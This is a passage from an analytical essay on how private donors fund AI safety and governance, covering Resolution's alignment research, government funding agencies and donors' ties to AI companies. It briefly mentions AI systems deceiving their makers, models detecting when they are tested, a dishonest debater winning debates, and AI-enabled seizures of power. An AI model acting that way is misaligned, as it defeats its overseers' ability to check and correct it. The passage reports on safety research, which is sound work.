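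Harris and Deb's argument is mainly about speed. Technology changes faster than governments can write rules, companies can threaten to leave countries that regulate them, and no country wants to restrain itself first. UN officials had told Harris and Deb that a full UN office for AI would be ready by the end of 2025, which the pair considered much too late. A donor could hire 50 to 60 experts at once and pay them for three years. The experts would help any government that wanted to write AI laws. They would also draft common standards and a model licensing system, watch for harms, and support public-interest research. The UN could then take over the institution.

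Their main precedent is the $1 billion that CNN founder Ted Turner promised to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding its dues. They also cite the Gates Foundation, which gave the World Health Organization $531 million in 2018–19, more than any other contributor except the United States, which gave $893 million.

A body without states behind it would have no authority to inspect a laboratory, demand a company's records or punish anyone who ignored its standards. Turner and Gates gave money to organisations that already had member governments, so their gifts don't show that a donor can create such an organisation. Harris and Deb accept part of this objection. They call the body "interim" because it would need a democratic mandate to succeed in the long run, and they want checks on the power of its funders.

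Private bodies sometimes acquire authority. A private foundation oversees the international accounting standards that more than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use. Its authority comes from the governments that adopted the standards. Many of them needed common rules for cross-border investment and had no strong reason to write their own. A private body would find it harder to gain authority over AI because the two most important governments, the United States and China, see AI as a source of military and economic power. China would also have trouble accepting a body whose founders wanted to bring AI "under democratic control".

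The budget looks too small for the plan. Fifty to sixty people working for three years is 150 to 180 years of expert work. If the gift were $30 million, there would be $167,000 to $200,000 for each year of work, including salary, travel, offices and all other expenses. That might be enough for legal advice and drafting, but not nearly enough for another item on the list, a worldwide pool of computing power for researchers.

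Some of the proposal is also out of date. The UN now has its global dialogue, which the General Assembly established by resolution (United Nations, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*), and a scientific panel that has issued a first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report*). Neither offers a small country quick help with drafting a law. A donor could pay an ordinary non-profit to provide that help for much less money and without claiming to speak for the world.

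### Money for middle powers

Funders can also support work on countries other than the two leaders. The Astralis Foundation's $10 million call, run with Macroscopic, offered grants mostly between $100,000 and $2 million. Its advisers included Bengio and the Oxford researcher Robert Trager, who have both signed several IDAIS statements.

The two funders expect either the United States or China to build the first AI systems that can take over AI research, probably within a decade. Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and similar countries would then have little say unless they had prepared. These "middle powers" have some leverage because they provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, host data centres, and have capable governments and skilled people. They could also evaluate models independently, or check whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement. The funders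 cite earlier efforts by such countries, including the EU's AI Act and a list of safety research priorities that Singapore brought Chinese and American researchers together to write.

The need for neutral verification is the most convincing part of this argument. Neither rival would trust the other's inspectors, and a verification team takes years to build, so somebody should start building one before there is a treaty. No ministry is likely to prioritize this while the treaty is hypothetical.

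Leverage is more doubtful. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, yet it has restricted their export to China largely in line with American wishes. A country that depends on the United States for its defence may be reluctant to use its position against American companies. It might also use any leverage to get its own businesses better access to AI, which is a reasonable national aim but does little for safety. Donors should therefore favour projects that specify what a government would ask for in return for its cooperation.

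Middle powers are also useful as hosts. Of the five IDAIS meetings, two were in Britain, two in China and one in Italy, with none in the United States.

### Propaganda, spying and the law

Critics of Pugwash thought the Soviet Union was using it for propaganda, and a US Senate subcommittee published a hostile report on the conferences in 1961. Eaton, whose donation had made the first meeting possible, added to the distrust of the conferences by openly admiring Soviet leaders and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and American scientists began to look for money elsewhere.

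A similar problem could affect AI talks. The Shanghai dialogue was held alongside China's main AI conference, where the government was also promoting its plans for a global AI organisation. Famous foreign scientists lent the conference some prestige, and in return they got to tell senior officials that AI systems deceive their makers. That seems a fair exchange, but organisers of such dialogues should keep control of the guest list and the final text.

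Each side may also use talks to learn about the other. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have defended dialogue partly because it gives Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. This argument may persuade a sceptical Congress, but Chinese security officials can read it too, and it could make Chinese scientists less willing to attend. Chinese officials can also gather information at the same meetings.

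American law allows scientists to discuss AI safety with Chinese colleagues, but telling a foreign citizen unpublished details of controlled technology can count as an export. In early 2025 the United States put Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. People from both had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, but nobody from either signed in Shanghai that July. There may be another explanation, but export controls could plausibly be keeping out the developers whom a safety dialogue most needs.

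Track II meetings are unofficial, but both governments can still restrict them. Since 2017 foreign non-profits have needed either official registration or a Chinese partner to work in China, so a foreign donor can't hold a meeting in Beijing that the authorities oppose. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

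Donors can reduce these risks without spending much. A meeting paid for by funders from several countries is harder to dismiss as a front than one paid for by a single American billionaire, and Chinese hosts can pay their own share. Participants can agree in advance to discuss only published technical work, and an export lawyer can advise on doubtful cases. The funders should publish what they gave and have no say over the statement. If they have invested in an AI company, as some of the largest donors have, someone else should probably pay for the meeting.

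## Research that public programmes cannot fund or reach late

Meetings between experts cost little, so a large funder has to spend most of its money on other things, and much of it goes to research. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator*, a page about a leadership programme, describes "an appetite for high-uncertainty, high-upside bets" and a preference for projects that other funders are likely to neglect. Donors often assume that governments will neglect these projects too.

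The main obstacles to public funding of research are legal limits, agency mandates, officials' reluctance, delay, and caution about work that will probably fail. A donor can check whether one of these applies by looking for a public programme that already funds the same work, and quite often there is one.

### Foreign grants and public pay scales

Private foundations can usually send money abroad easily. For example, Coefficient Giving, an American funder, supports BlueDot Impact in London. Public funders often have to spend at home. When UK AISI offered grants for research on AI's wider effects on society, applicants had to be based in Britain, according to ResearchConnect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*.

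But the same institute has paid for research abroad. It opened its Challenge Fund to researchers and non-profits worldwide, as the UK government (2025) announced, and the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project went to eight countries. One grant pays five researchers in Germany to work full time for two years on whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). Limits on foreign grants therefore depend on the scheme, and a donor should read each scheme's rules before assuming that a foreign team cannot get public funding.

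Pay is a harder problem to solve. A UK AISI job advert, *Expression of Interest*, offers technical staff £65,000 to £145,000. UK AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the basic salary to reach this range, which is high for the civil service. Ordinary federal salaries in the United States reach a maximum of slightly under $200,000, close to the top of the British range. Frontier developers pay their senior researchers several times as much, and some private groups now pay more than governments.

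Still, a pay scale for officials doesn't stop a government from funding a subject. It can give grants to universities or non-profits that set their own salaries, although some agencies, such as the US National Institutes of Health, limit how much of a salary their grants will cover.

### Subjects that officials would rather avoid

Forethought, a donor-funded research group in Oxford, published a study in 2025 of how a small group, possibly including a head of government, could use AI to seize power. Coups have often failed because soldiers and officials refused to obey, but AI systems that could do their jobs might not refuse. An AI safety institute advises ministers, so it is badly placed to investigate what those ministers might do with such systems.

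Governments readily pay for research on how other states misuse technology. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, for instance, has studied Chinese surveillance with Australian and American public money. Public funders sometimes support criticism of their own government too. The Economic and Social Research Council, a British public body, funded a project at the University of Essex whose researchers examined the London police's trials of live facial recognition. In their 2019 report, the researchers could confirm only 8 of the system's 42 matches as correct, and they doubted that the trials were lawful. The council could support this work because academics propose the subjects and other academics judge the proposals, so no minister had to approve a study of the police.

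That protection is weaker in the United States. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for misinformation research, work the administration regarded as a cover for censorship. A researcher in the US who wanted to study how a president might misuse AI would have good reason to prefer private money.

Governments are similarly reluctant to fund work on halting AI development, because most want their AI industries to grow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a donor-funded non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model and require large collections of chips to be monitored. No public programme appears to fund the drafting of such a treaty. However, the US State Department paid a company called Gladstone AI about $250,000 for a study whose 2024 report recommended that Congress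 make it illegal to train models above a certain level of computing power. The report carried a notice that it didn't represent the government's views, and the department didn't adopt the recommendation.

A minister who funds research on whether AI systems could be conscious, or have interests that people ought to respect, risks ridicule more than scandal. In 2025 three private funders, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund, offered fellowships and project grants on the subject. The closest public equivalent may be the European Research Council's grant to Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, for a project on animal sentience. Birch's 2024 book from that project, *The Edge of Sentience*, also covers AI. Philosophers can therefore get public money for this work, at least as part of a larger project, but a programme devoted to AI seems to need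 donors.

Donors can be reluctant as well. Good Ventures, the field's largest funder, reportedly stopped funding work on digital minds in 2024, leaving the subject to smaller funders.

### What Resolution plans to do

The best-known recent case of donor-funded research is Resolution, a non-profit betting on theory. Geoffrey Irving, until then UK AISI's chief scientist, launched it in June 2026, at first under the name Sequent. Its main office is in Berkeley, and some staff are in London and Melbourne. The founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, both from UK AISI's alignment team, and several people from Timaeus, a small research group. Daniel Murfet, one of the founders from Timaeus, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution wants to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

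Frontier developers mostly work on alignment by training a model, testing it and correcting what goes wrong. Irving told 80,000 Hours in August that this approach might be enough, but that all the evidence so far comes from models whose work people can still check. A model far more capable than its supervisors might behave differently, and Irving thinks one could exist within two or three years. At DeepMind, Irving worked on Sparrow, a model that had learned to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems.

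Resolution is looking for reasons to expect, before anyone trains an AI system, that the system's good behaviour in tests will continue outside them. The strongest reason would be a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which are the basis of today's AI. Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for neural networks, but it hopes to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

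| Area | What the researchers want to know |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | How can people use AI models to check work that they couldn't check alone? |
| Learning theory | Why does training produce one habit in a model instead of another, and at what point? |
| Personas | Which traits come bundled together, so that training one also changes others? |
| Game theory | What behaviour do models settle into when they train with or against each other? |
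| Heuristic arguments | How can researchers estimate the risk of rare bad behaviour without waiting to see it? |

Debate, a form of scalable oversight that Irving helped develop, shows the kind of problem these researchers face. Two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems that the judge had not seen. A dishonest debater could win by giving a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong. Nobody has a good solution yet, and two very capable models could have the same problem.

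Resolution expects progress in one area to help with others. For example, learning theory might show when in training a habit forms, and scalable oversight might show which habit to encourage then. Resolution argues that teams in separate organisations might exchange ideas only every six months, which would allow few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. Teams in a single organisation can also share the cost of good security, which developers may require before they let outsiders use their strongest models.

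AI models are supposed to do much of the work. Irving thinks theory is easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. But someone still has to choose what to prove, and a correct proof about a poor definition of safety is useless. Irving and colleagues have published a paper on how automated alignment research could go wrong.

The founders say that every one of their bets could fail. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. They probably aren't, because all five depend on theory being useful for large neural networks. If there is a 50 per cent chance that theory is useful, and each bet has a 20 per cent chance of success if it is, the chance of at least one success falls to 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones the portfolio is still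 a reasonable hits-based grant if a success would be very valuable.

A failure could also be useful. Complexity theorists have become famous for proving that whole families of methods can't settle a question, and Irving wants Resolution to treat similar results about alignment as achievements. These results might persuade governments to slow AI development, or at least save other researchers time.

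A good result wouldn't help much if developers ignored it. Irving expects that safe training methods may be slower than unsafe ones, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and a company in a close race would find that delay hard to accept. The research's value therefore depends partly on whether advocates and diplomats can persuade competitors to slow down together.

### What the grant paid for and what the institute lost

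Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and its $160 million grant is the largest it has made for AI safety. Resolution initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. According to Resolution, the grant guarantees $108 million, including a small budget for grants to other groups, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use, but as described, they don't depend on whether the research is working. That is defensible for theory, which may have little to show after two years, but Coefficient Giving will need some other way to decide when to stop funding it.

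At $1.33 to the pound, $160 million is about £120 million. That is as much as UK AISI's planned budget for two years and more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. An outside team could get at most £1 million from that round, although UK AISI also offered some winners computing credits and help from its own researchers. It said its coalition might consider larger projects in future.

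The Alignment Project and Resolution are much closer in subject than in budget. ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists computational complexity, game theory and learning theory among the project's priorities, and all three are also in Resolution's plan. Britain was therefore paying for risky alignment theory before Resolution existed. It spread the money over 60 projects instead of building one large team, and spreading it is arguably safer when nobody knows which approach will work. Resolution tries to keep some of that variety by letting its research directors choose their own topics and staff.

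Irving, who founded the most expensive donor-funded research group, still advocates working in a public institute, and his move isn't evidence that government failed him. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives family reasons for returning to California, calls the institute his favourite job to date and says he will stay on as an adviser. He also thinks the friction of working in government had eased in many ways. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute was less bureaucratic than DeepMind when he arrived, and that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for government.

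His colleagues from the alignment team haven't explained their reasons in as much detail. They may have wanted to keep working with Irving, or they may have wanted the money. Resolution advertises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though it won't match the shares that frontier developers offer.

UK AISI now has hundreds of staff, so losing a few people disrupts it less than it would a small charity. But according to Irving, who had been advising most of its research teams, it finds senior researchers much harder to hire than talented juniors. The people who left had also run the Alignment Project. Their departure may have had nothing to do with the lack of a second round, but losing the team that ran a grant scheme is unlikely to make it easier to repeat.

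Other senior people changed jobs at about the same time. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the institute's interim director returned to GCHQ in August and that Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy official, was due to leave in October to run a private foundation. UKTN also describes DSIT, the institute's original department, as scrapped.

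The research may also have lost some influence with governments, since Irving found that some of them listen only to other governments. When UK AISI presented work by private groups such as METR alongside its own, officials abroad took it more seriously than if METR had presented it alone. Resolution will need UK AISI, or a similar institute, to do the same for its results.

The case shows that a donor can assemble a large, well-paid team within months and give it more computing than a public grant scheme would. It is too early to know whether the team will discover anything, and some of the work would have happened anyway at UK AISI and Timaeus. Other newcomers to the field include RESI, a non-profit institute that also seeks mathematical guarantees of safety and whose founders come partly from cryptography.

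### Governments that pay for long shots

The most serious objection to leaving risky research to donors is that governments already have agencies to fund it. In America, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gives its programme managers a few years and a lot of freedom to pursue ideas that may fail. In 2013 it awarded Moderna, then a little-known company, up to $25 million to develop medicines based on messenger RNA, seven years before the technology produced vaccines for COVID-19.

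DARPA's programme on quantifying AI seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do and when it will fail, an aim close to Resolution's. Another programme, SABER, pays for teams that attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses. But DARPA serves defence, so its managers have less reason to study a superhuman system that deceives its makers than to study a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank.

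Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is closer to what donors have in mind, because the 2022 law that created it explicitly lets it favour research with a high risk of failure. ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers and has its own £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to build a system that checks an AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and lets through only those it can show to be safe enough. An early use might be balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid.

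ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the programme's machine learning work. It dropped that plan in late 2025, as frontier models improved, and shifted its effort towards mathematical tools. Willingness to change course is a good quality in a funder of high-risk research, but the decision was bad luck for anyone who had spent months preparing an application.

Governments pay for theory, accept failure and sometimes consider large grants to one team, so caution is a poor general explanation for what they don't fund. But they rarely make a bet as large as Resolution in a few weeks. To match it, ARIA would have had to spend about two-thirds of its £184 million annual budget. Coefficient Giving's advantage here comes from its wealth and speed, and it would shrink if ARIA's budget grew as planned.

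### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. It is paying talent scouts and offering a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder. Teams can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then up to $20 million to grow, and a few may get more than $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Foreign groups and some companies with a public purpose are eligible, and founders can pay competitive salaries.

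Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* argues that there are "critical, basic problems that no one owns". It compares AI with industries that already have systems for preventing disasters. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and disease surveillance, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance.

Most of these examples are public bodies. The auditors are private, but the law requires many companies to hire them. An accident investigator is useful largely because an airline can't refuse to hand over the flight recorder, and a new charity would have no such power over an AI developer. The claim that nobody is responsible for these problems in AI is also exaggerated, since the British and American institutes test models and the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers.

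A private body can sometimes develop methods first and gain authority later. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 with money from insurers worried about fires. Insurers and city inspectors came to rely on its mark, and many American building codes now call for equipment that a recognised laboratory has tested. Tailwind's founders should therefore decide early who might eventually require developers to use their service. An insurer or a large customer could impose that requirement sooner than Congress.

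Tailwind could also worsen the shortage it is meant to relieve. Coefficient Giving regards talent as the main limit on progress, and Resolution admits that it may be competing with other new groups for the same experienced people. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. UK AISI is good at attracting such researchers, so it could end up training people whom donor-funded groups then hire away. In return, donors could pay for senior researchers to spend a year or two at the institute, if its rules allow. They could also back new teams inside existing organisations, which Coefficient Giving says it will consider.

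### The obstacle that holds up best

A government's unwillingness to fund research is the best reason for a donor to step in, at least when the research concerns the government's own conduct. A government that wants better scientists can raise their pay, as Britain did with its allowance, and one that wants faster research can set money aside in advance. Ministers have a much harder time overcoming their own reluctance to fund a study of how ministers might abuse AI. Arm's-length research councils can help, but they mostly wait for academics to apply, and the American cancellations show how quickly a government can remove that option.

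The case for private funding is weaker for research on AI consciousness, where the main obstacle to public funding is embarrassment and a research council can fund the work with little difficulty. Research on halting AI development falls in between. A government might change its mind about a halt after a serious accident, and would then need a plan that somebody had already written.

At $250,000 a year per researcher, putting 20 people on each of the three subjects would cost $15 million a year, less than a tenth of Resolution's grant. The controversy that deters officials may also put off the largest donors, which would leave these subjects to funders with less money and less to lose in Washington.

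## How independent and accountable private funders are

A private funder can be independent of government without being independent of frontier AI developers. A donor willing to fund research on how ministers might abuse AI may still hesitate to fund research that would hurt an AI company. A foundation can be fairly safe from White House pressure while its wealth depends on Anthropic's share price. Safety groups also need to be independent enough of any single donor to carry on if they lose their largest funder.

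The case for private money depends on its being independent of politicians and AI companies, and on its coming from more than one source. A private laboratory can make up for the reports CAISSI no longer publishes only if politicians can't silence the laboratory too. Readers have less reason to trust its results on a company's models if the company's owners are paying for the work. And if one foundation supports most such laboratories, a subject the foundation dislikes may get hardly any research. Private funders are better protected from politicians than CAISSI is, but dependence on AI wealth and concentration among a few funders are bigger problems for them.

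### How much money comes from AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026).

Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Together with earlier pledges, the fund would commit about 20 per cent of the company's shares to public benefit (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

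The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) puts the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth about $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at around $850 billion earlier in 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

| Holder | Stake | Rough value | Known plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $130–220 billion | Life sciences, civil society and AI resilience |
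| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their own shares | $112 billion | No recipients named |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | $75 billion | No recipients named |
| Anthropic's staff and other earlier pledges | About 7.5% of Anthropic (estimate) | About $110 billion | Up to each donor |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Early stake in Anthropic | Billions | Held by a non-profit they haven't named |
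| Tallinn | Early stake in Anthropic | Not public | Proceeds go to AI safety |

Most of this money will probably go to other causes. The one example Anthropic gives for its fund is helping workers harmed by AI, and the company intends to keep its own safety research in-house. But a small share would be enough to transform the field. If the co-founders gave 1 per cent of their pledge to AI safety each year, that would be $1.1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026.

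Most private AI safety funding in 2025 didn't come from AI shares. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of that funding, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook. But dependence on AI shares is growing, and new donors may not spread their money very widely. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for the new wealth.

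### Whether donors spare the companies that made them rich

If a donor-funded laboratory published a test result that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, the co-founders' pledge would lose more than $1 billion in value. Even someone who planned to give every dollar away would have a reason to wish the result had stayed private.

Critics suspect that this already affects grants. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The personal ties are close. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's forerunner, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the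 company in early 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

There is little evidence that these ties have influenced funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay that is very critical of them, found no sign that Karnofsky's job had affected Coefficient Giving's grants, though it also found nothing that would prevent this. As for Elmore's accusation, Coefficient Giving may simply think that protests don't work. Good Ventures did stop funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt AI development. But it dropped digital minds and several other subjects around the same time, most of which have no bearing on Anthropic's profits, so worry about reputation fits this pattern better than loyalty to Anthropic.

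Some evidence also favours the donors. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. SaferAI has still downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. However, Anthropic remained at the top of the ranking, and one of its researchers advises SaferAI on its methods, so it is unclear whether an unconnected group would have been harsher. Tallinn's fund also favours speed limits and off-switches for AI, which are unlikely to raise Anthropic's share price.

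Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents is weaker evidence of funders' independence than it seems. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so a funder with a stake in Anthropic had nothing to lose by paying for the investigation. An equally thorough investigation of Anthropic would be a better test.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it themselves. Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic, and AI in general, may be advancing too fast for society to control, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The transfer removes the motive of personal gain, but they still have a reason to want the shares to do well, because the non-profit will have less to give away if the shares fall.

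Shared beliefs probably influence funding decisions more than deliberate favours do. Many people at Anthropic and at donor-funded safety groups know each other, and many think it is better for careful people to build powerful AI than to leave it to others. A funder who agrees will prefer testing models to campaigning against them, even without thinking about share prices, and conflict-of-interest rules can do little about that preference.

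Safety groups' rules on taking money from AI companies and their staff differ widely. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from their executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center turns down gifts from frontier developers and, at present, from their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI have published no policy on donations from those companies' staff. These differences matter more now that Anthropic's safety policy calls for reviews by outside bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the groups that would review it.

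Refusing the money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either, because a company that dislikes METR's reports can still withdraw METR's access to unreleased models.

### What a fall in AI shares would do

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI companies' shares crash, many donors will become poorer at once, so a group with five funders may be no more secure than a group with one.

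The field has lost a large donor before. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, which had promised grants to many safety groups. Some people had already left their jobs because they were counting on that money. Grantees also faced demands to return what they had received, because much of it had come from fraud. Such demands are unlikely to happen again. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry failed.

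Some donors see an advantage in holding AI shares, an approach known as mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donor has more money when the danger is greatest, while slow progress leaves the donor with less money but also less to worry about. This works as long as share prices follow AI progress. But shares could also fall because of a serious accident or a strict new law, when demand for safety research would be highest, and a crash wouldn't make existing models any safer.

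A donor can protect a grantee by selling enough shares to cover a grant as soon as it promises the money. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion in AI shares and has promised $300 million over three years. If the shares lose 80 per cent of their value before it has paid anything, it can't keep all its promises. If it had sold $300 million worth first, its current grantees would be safe and only its future grants would shrink. Safety groups should also be careful about hiring in expectation of donations from the Anthropic listing, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

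### Depending on one donor

Coefficient Giving's share of the six largest funders' money fell to a little under 60 per cent in 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a lower figure, 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. But the essay puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding since 2017 at $336 million, less than the funder committed in 2025 alone.

Individual groups can depend on one funder more than the field does on average. In early 2025 some got about 80 per cent of their budgets from Good Ventures. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small group whose request for $1 million Coefficient Giving had turned down, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Applying for public money wasn't always an independent alternative, because the National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

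Redwood's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The essay cites this drop to show how fragile the field is. The drop exaggerates Redwood's difficulties, because American charities usually record all of a multi-year grant in the year the funder promises it, and Redwood had savings. Still, its assets shrank from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, and it would have struggled to last much longer without a large new grant.

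Good Ventures also has firm limits on what it will fund, which Coefficient Giving says exclude some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. By early 2025 it had stopped supporting groups linked to the rationalist community, a movement around the online forum LessWrong that was among the first to worry about AI. Many think tanks outside the United States avoid Good Ventures' money because they don't want to look like an arm of an American donor. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) recalls that such restrictions weren't a serious problem in two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, but some colleagues found them much more frustrating.

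### The claim that outside donors get two to five times as much

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it could typically point other donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Marginal spending means the least valuable grants that Good Ventures still makes, so the recommended grants aren't necessarily more cost-effective than its average grant.

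Coefficient Giving gives four reasons why other donors' money is more valuable than Good Ventures'. Good Ventures leaves some excellent projects unfunded because they are outside its scope, policy groups gain credibility from donors who suit their audience, and independent funders can correct a dominant funder's mistakes. The fourth reason is that the whole field is short of money, with about a twentieth of what philanthropists spend on climate change. This doesn't support the claim, because a general shortage makes all donors' money more valuable, including Good Ventures'.

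Matching adds less than it seems to. Suppose a group limits Good Ventures to half its budget. If a new donor gives the group $1 million, Good Ventures can match it, but that money has to come out of its marginal grants. If the group is no better than those grants, the new donor has added $1 million worth of work, not $2 million. If the group is twice as good, the new donor has added $3 million worth, which is $4 million from the group minus the $1 million lost elsewhere. But if Good Ventures has money that its advisers lack the time to place, the match may displace nothing, and the new donor then adds close to $2 million worth of work even if the group is no better than the marginal grants.

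Coefficient Giving didn't publish the estimates behind its figure, and it wants more donors to take its advice. But it was also admitting that its main backer's last dollar achieved relatively little. An adviser to a Survival and Flourishing Fund round had reached a similar view early that year, guessing that groups outside Good Ventures' scope faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did.

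Funding growth in 2026 has probably reduced the advantage. Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, while the other five funders' giving rose about five and a half times. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to how much a type of funder already spends, the original range of 2 to 5 would shrink to about 1 to 2.6. Without the OpenAI Foundation, which seems unlikely to fund what Good Ventures avoids, the range would be about 1.5 to 4. These estimates are rough because much of the new money may be going to the same groups as before.

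The part of the claim that depends on who the donor is should hold for longer. If a conservative think tank would lose Republican readers by taking Moskovitz's money, it doesn't benefit when he has more to give.

### Which donors suit which work

Two donors with the same budget and the same views can therefore have quite different comparative advantages.

| Donor | Can fund | Why others find it hard | Should usually leave to others |
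|---|---|---|---|
| European | Policy groups in Brussels, London and other capitals | American money makes them look like foreign lobbyists | Work aimed at Congress |
| Right-of-centre American | Conservative groups working on AI | Republican offices may distrust groups with liberal donors | Groups that mainly advise Democrats |
| Small individual donor | People and new groups that need less than $250,000 | Large funders lack the staff to find and check them | Laboratories that need tens of millions |
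| AI company employee | Expensive technical research | Outsiders get no matching gift and may know the work less well | Evaluators and reporters who cover the employer |
| Donor with no AI shares | Evaluators, investigators and critics of the industry | Money from AI wealth costs them trust | Nothing in particular |

A small donor can have a large effect by giving early. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme run by some Stanford students, which had five fellows in its first round. The programme, now called MATS, trains about 100 researchers at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work in AI safety or security. A moderately rich person could have made that first grant, although most students' side projects don't achieve anything similar.

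Employees are in the most unusual position. Anthropic once matched early staff members' donations three to one, according to Olson, and it still matches gifts of shares. Suppose an employee on the old terms and a retired lawyer who owns no AI shares each have $1 million to give. The employee's gift would be worth $4 million to a technical laboratory but nothing to an evaluator that refuses it. Since the lawyer can give $1 million to either, the lawyer should fund the evaluator, even if the laboratory looks like the better organisation, and trust the employee to support the laboratory.

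### The objection from democracy

In a democracy, voters and the people they elect are supposed to decide how to govern a powerful technology. Reich's defence of foundations, discussed earlier, starts by criticising them on these grounds. The same freedom that lets a foundation take risks means that voters can't remove its trustees. A foundation can also last forever, and the tax system subsidises it.

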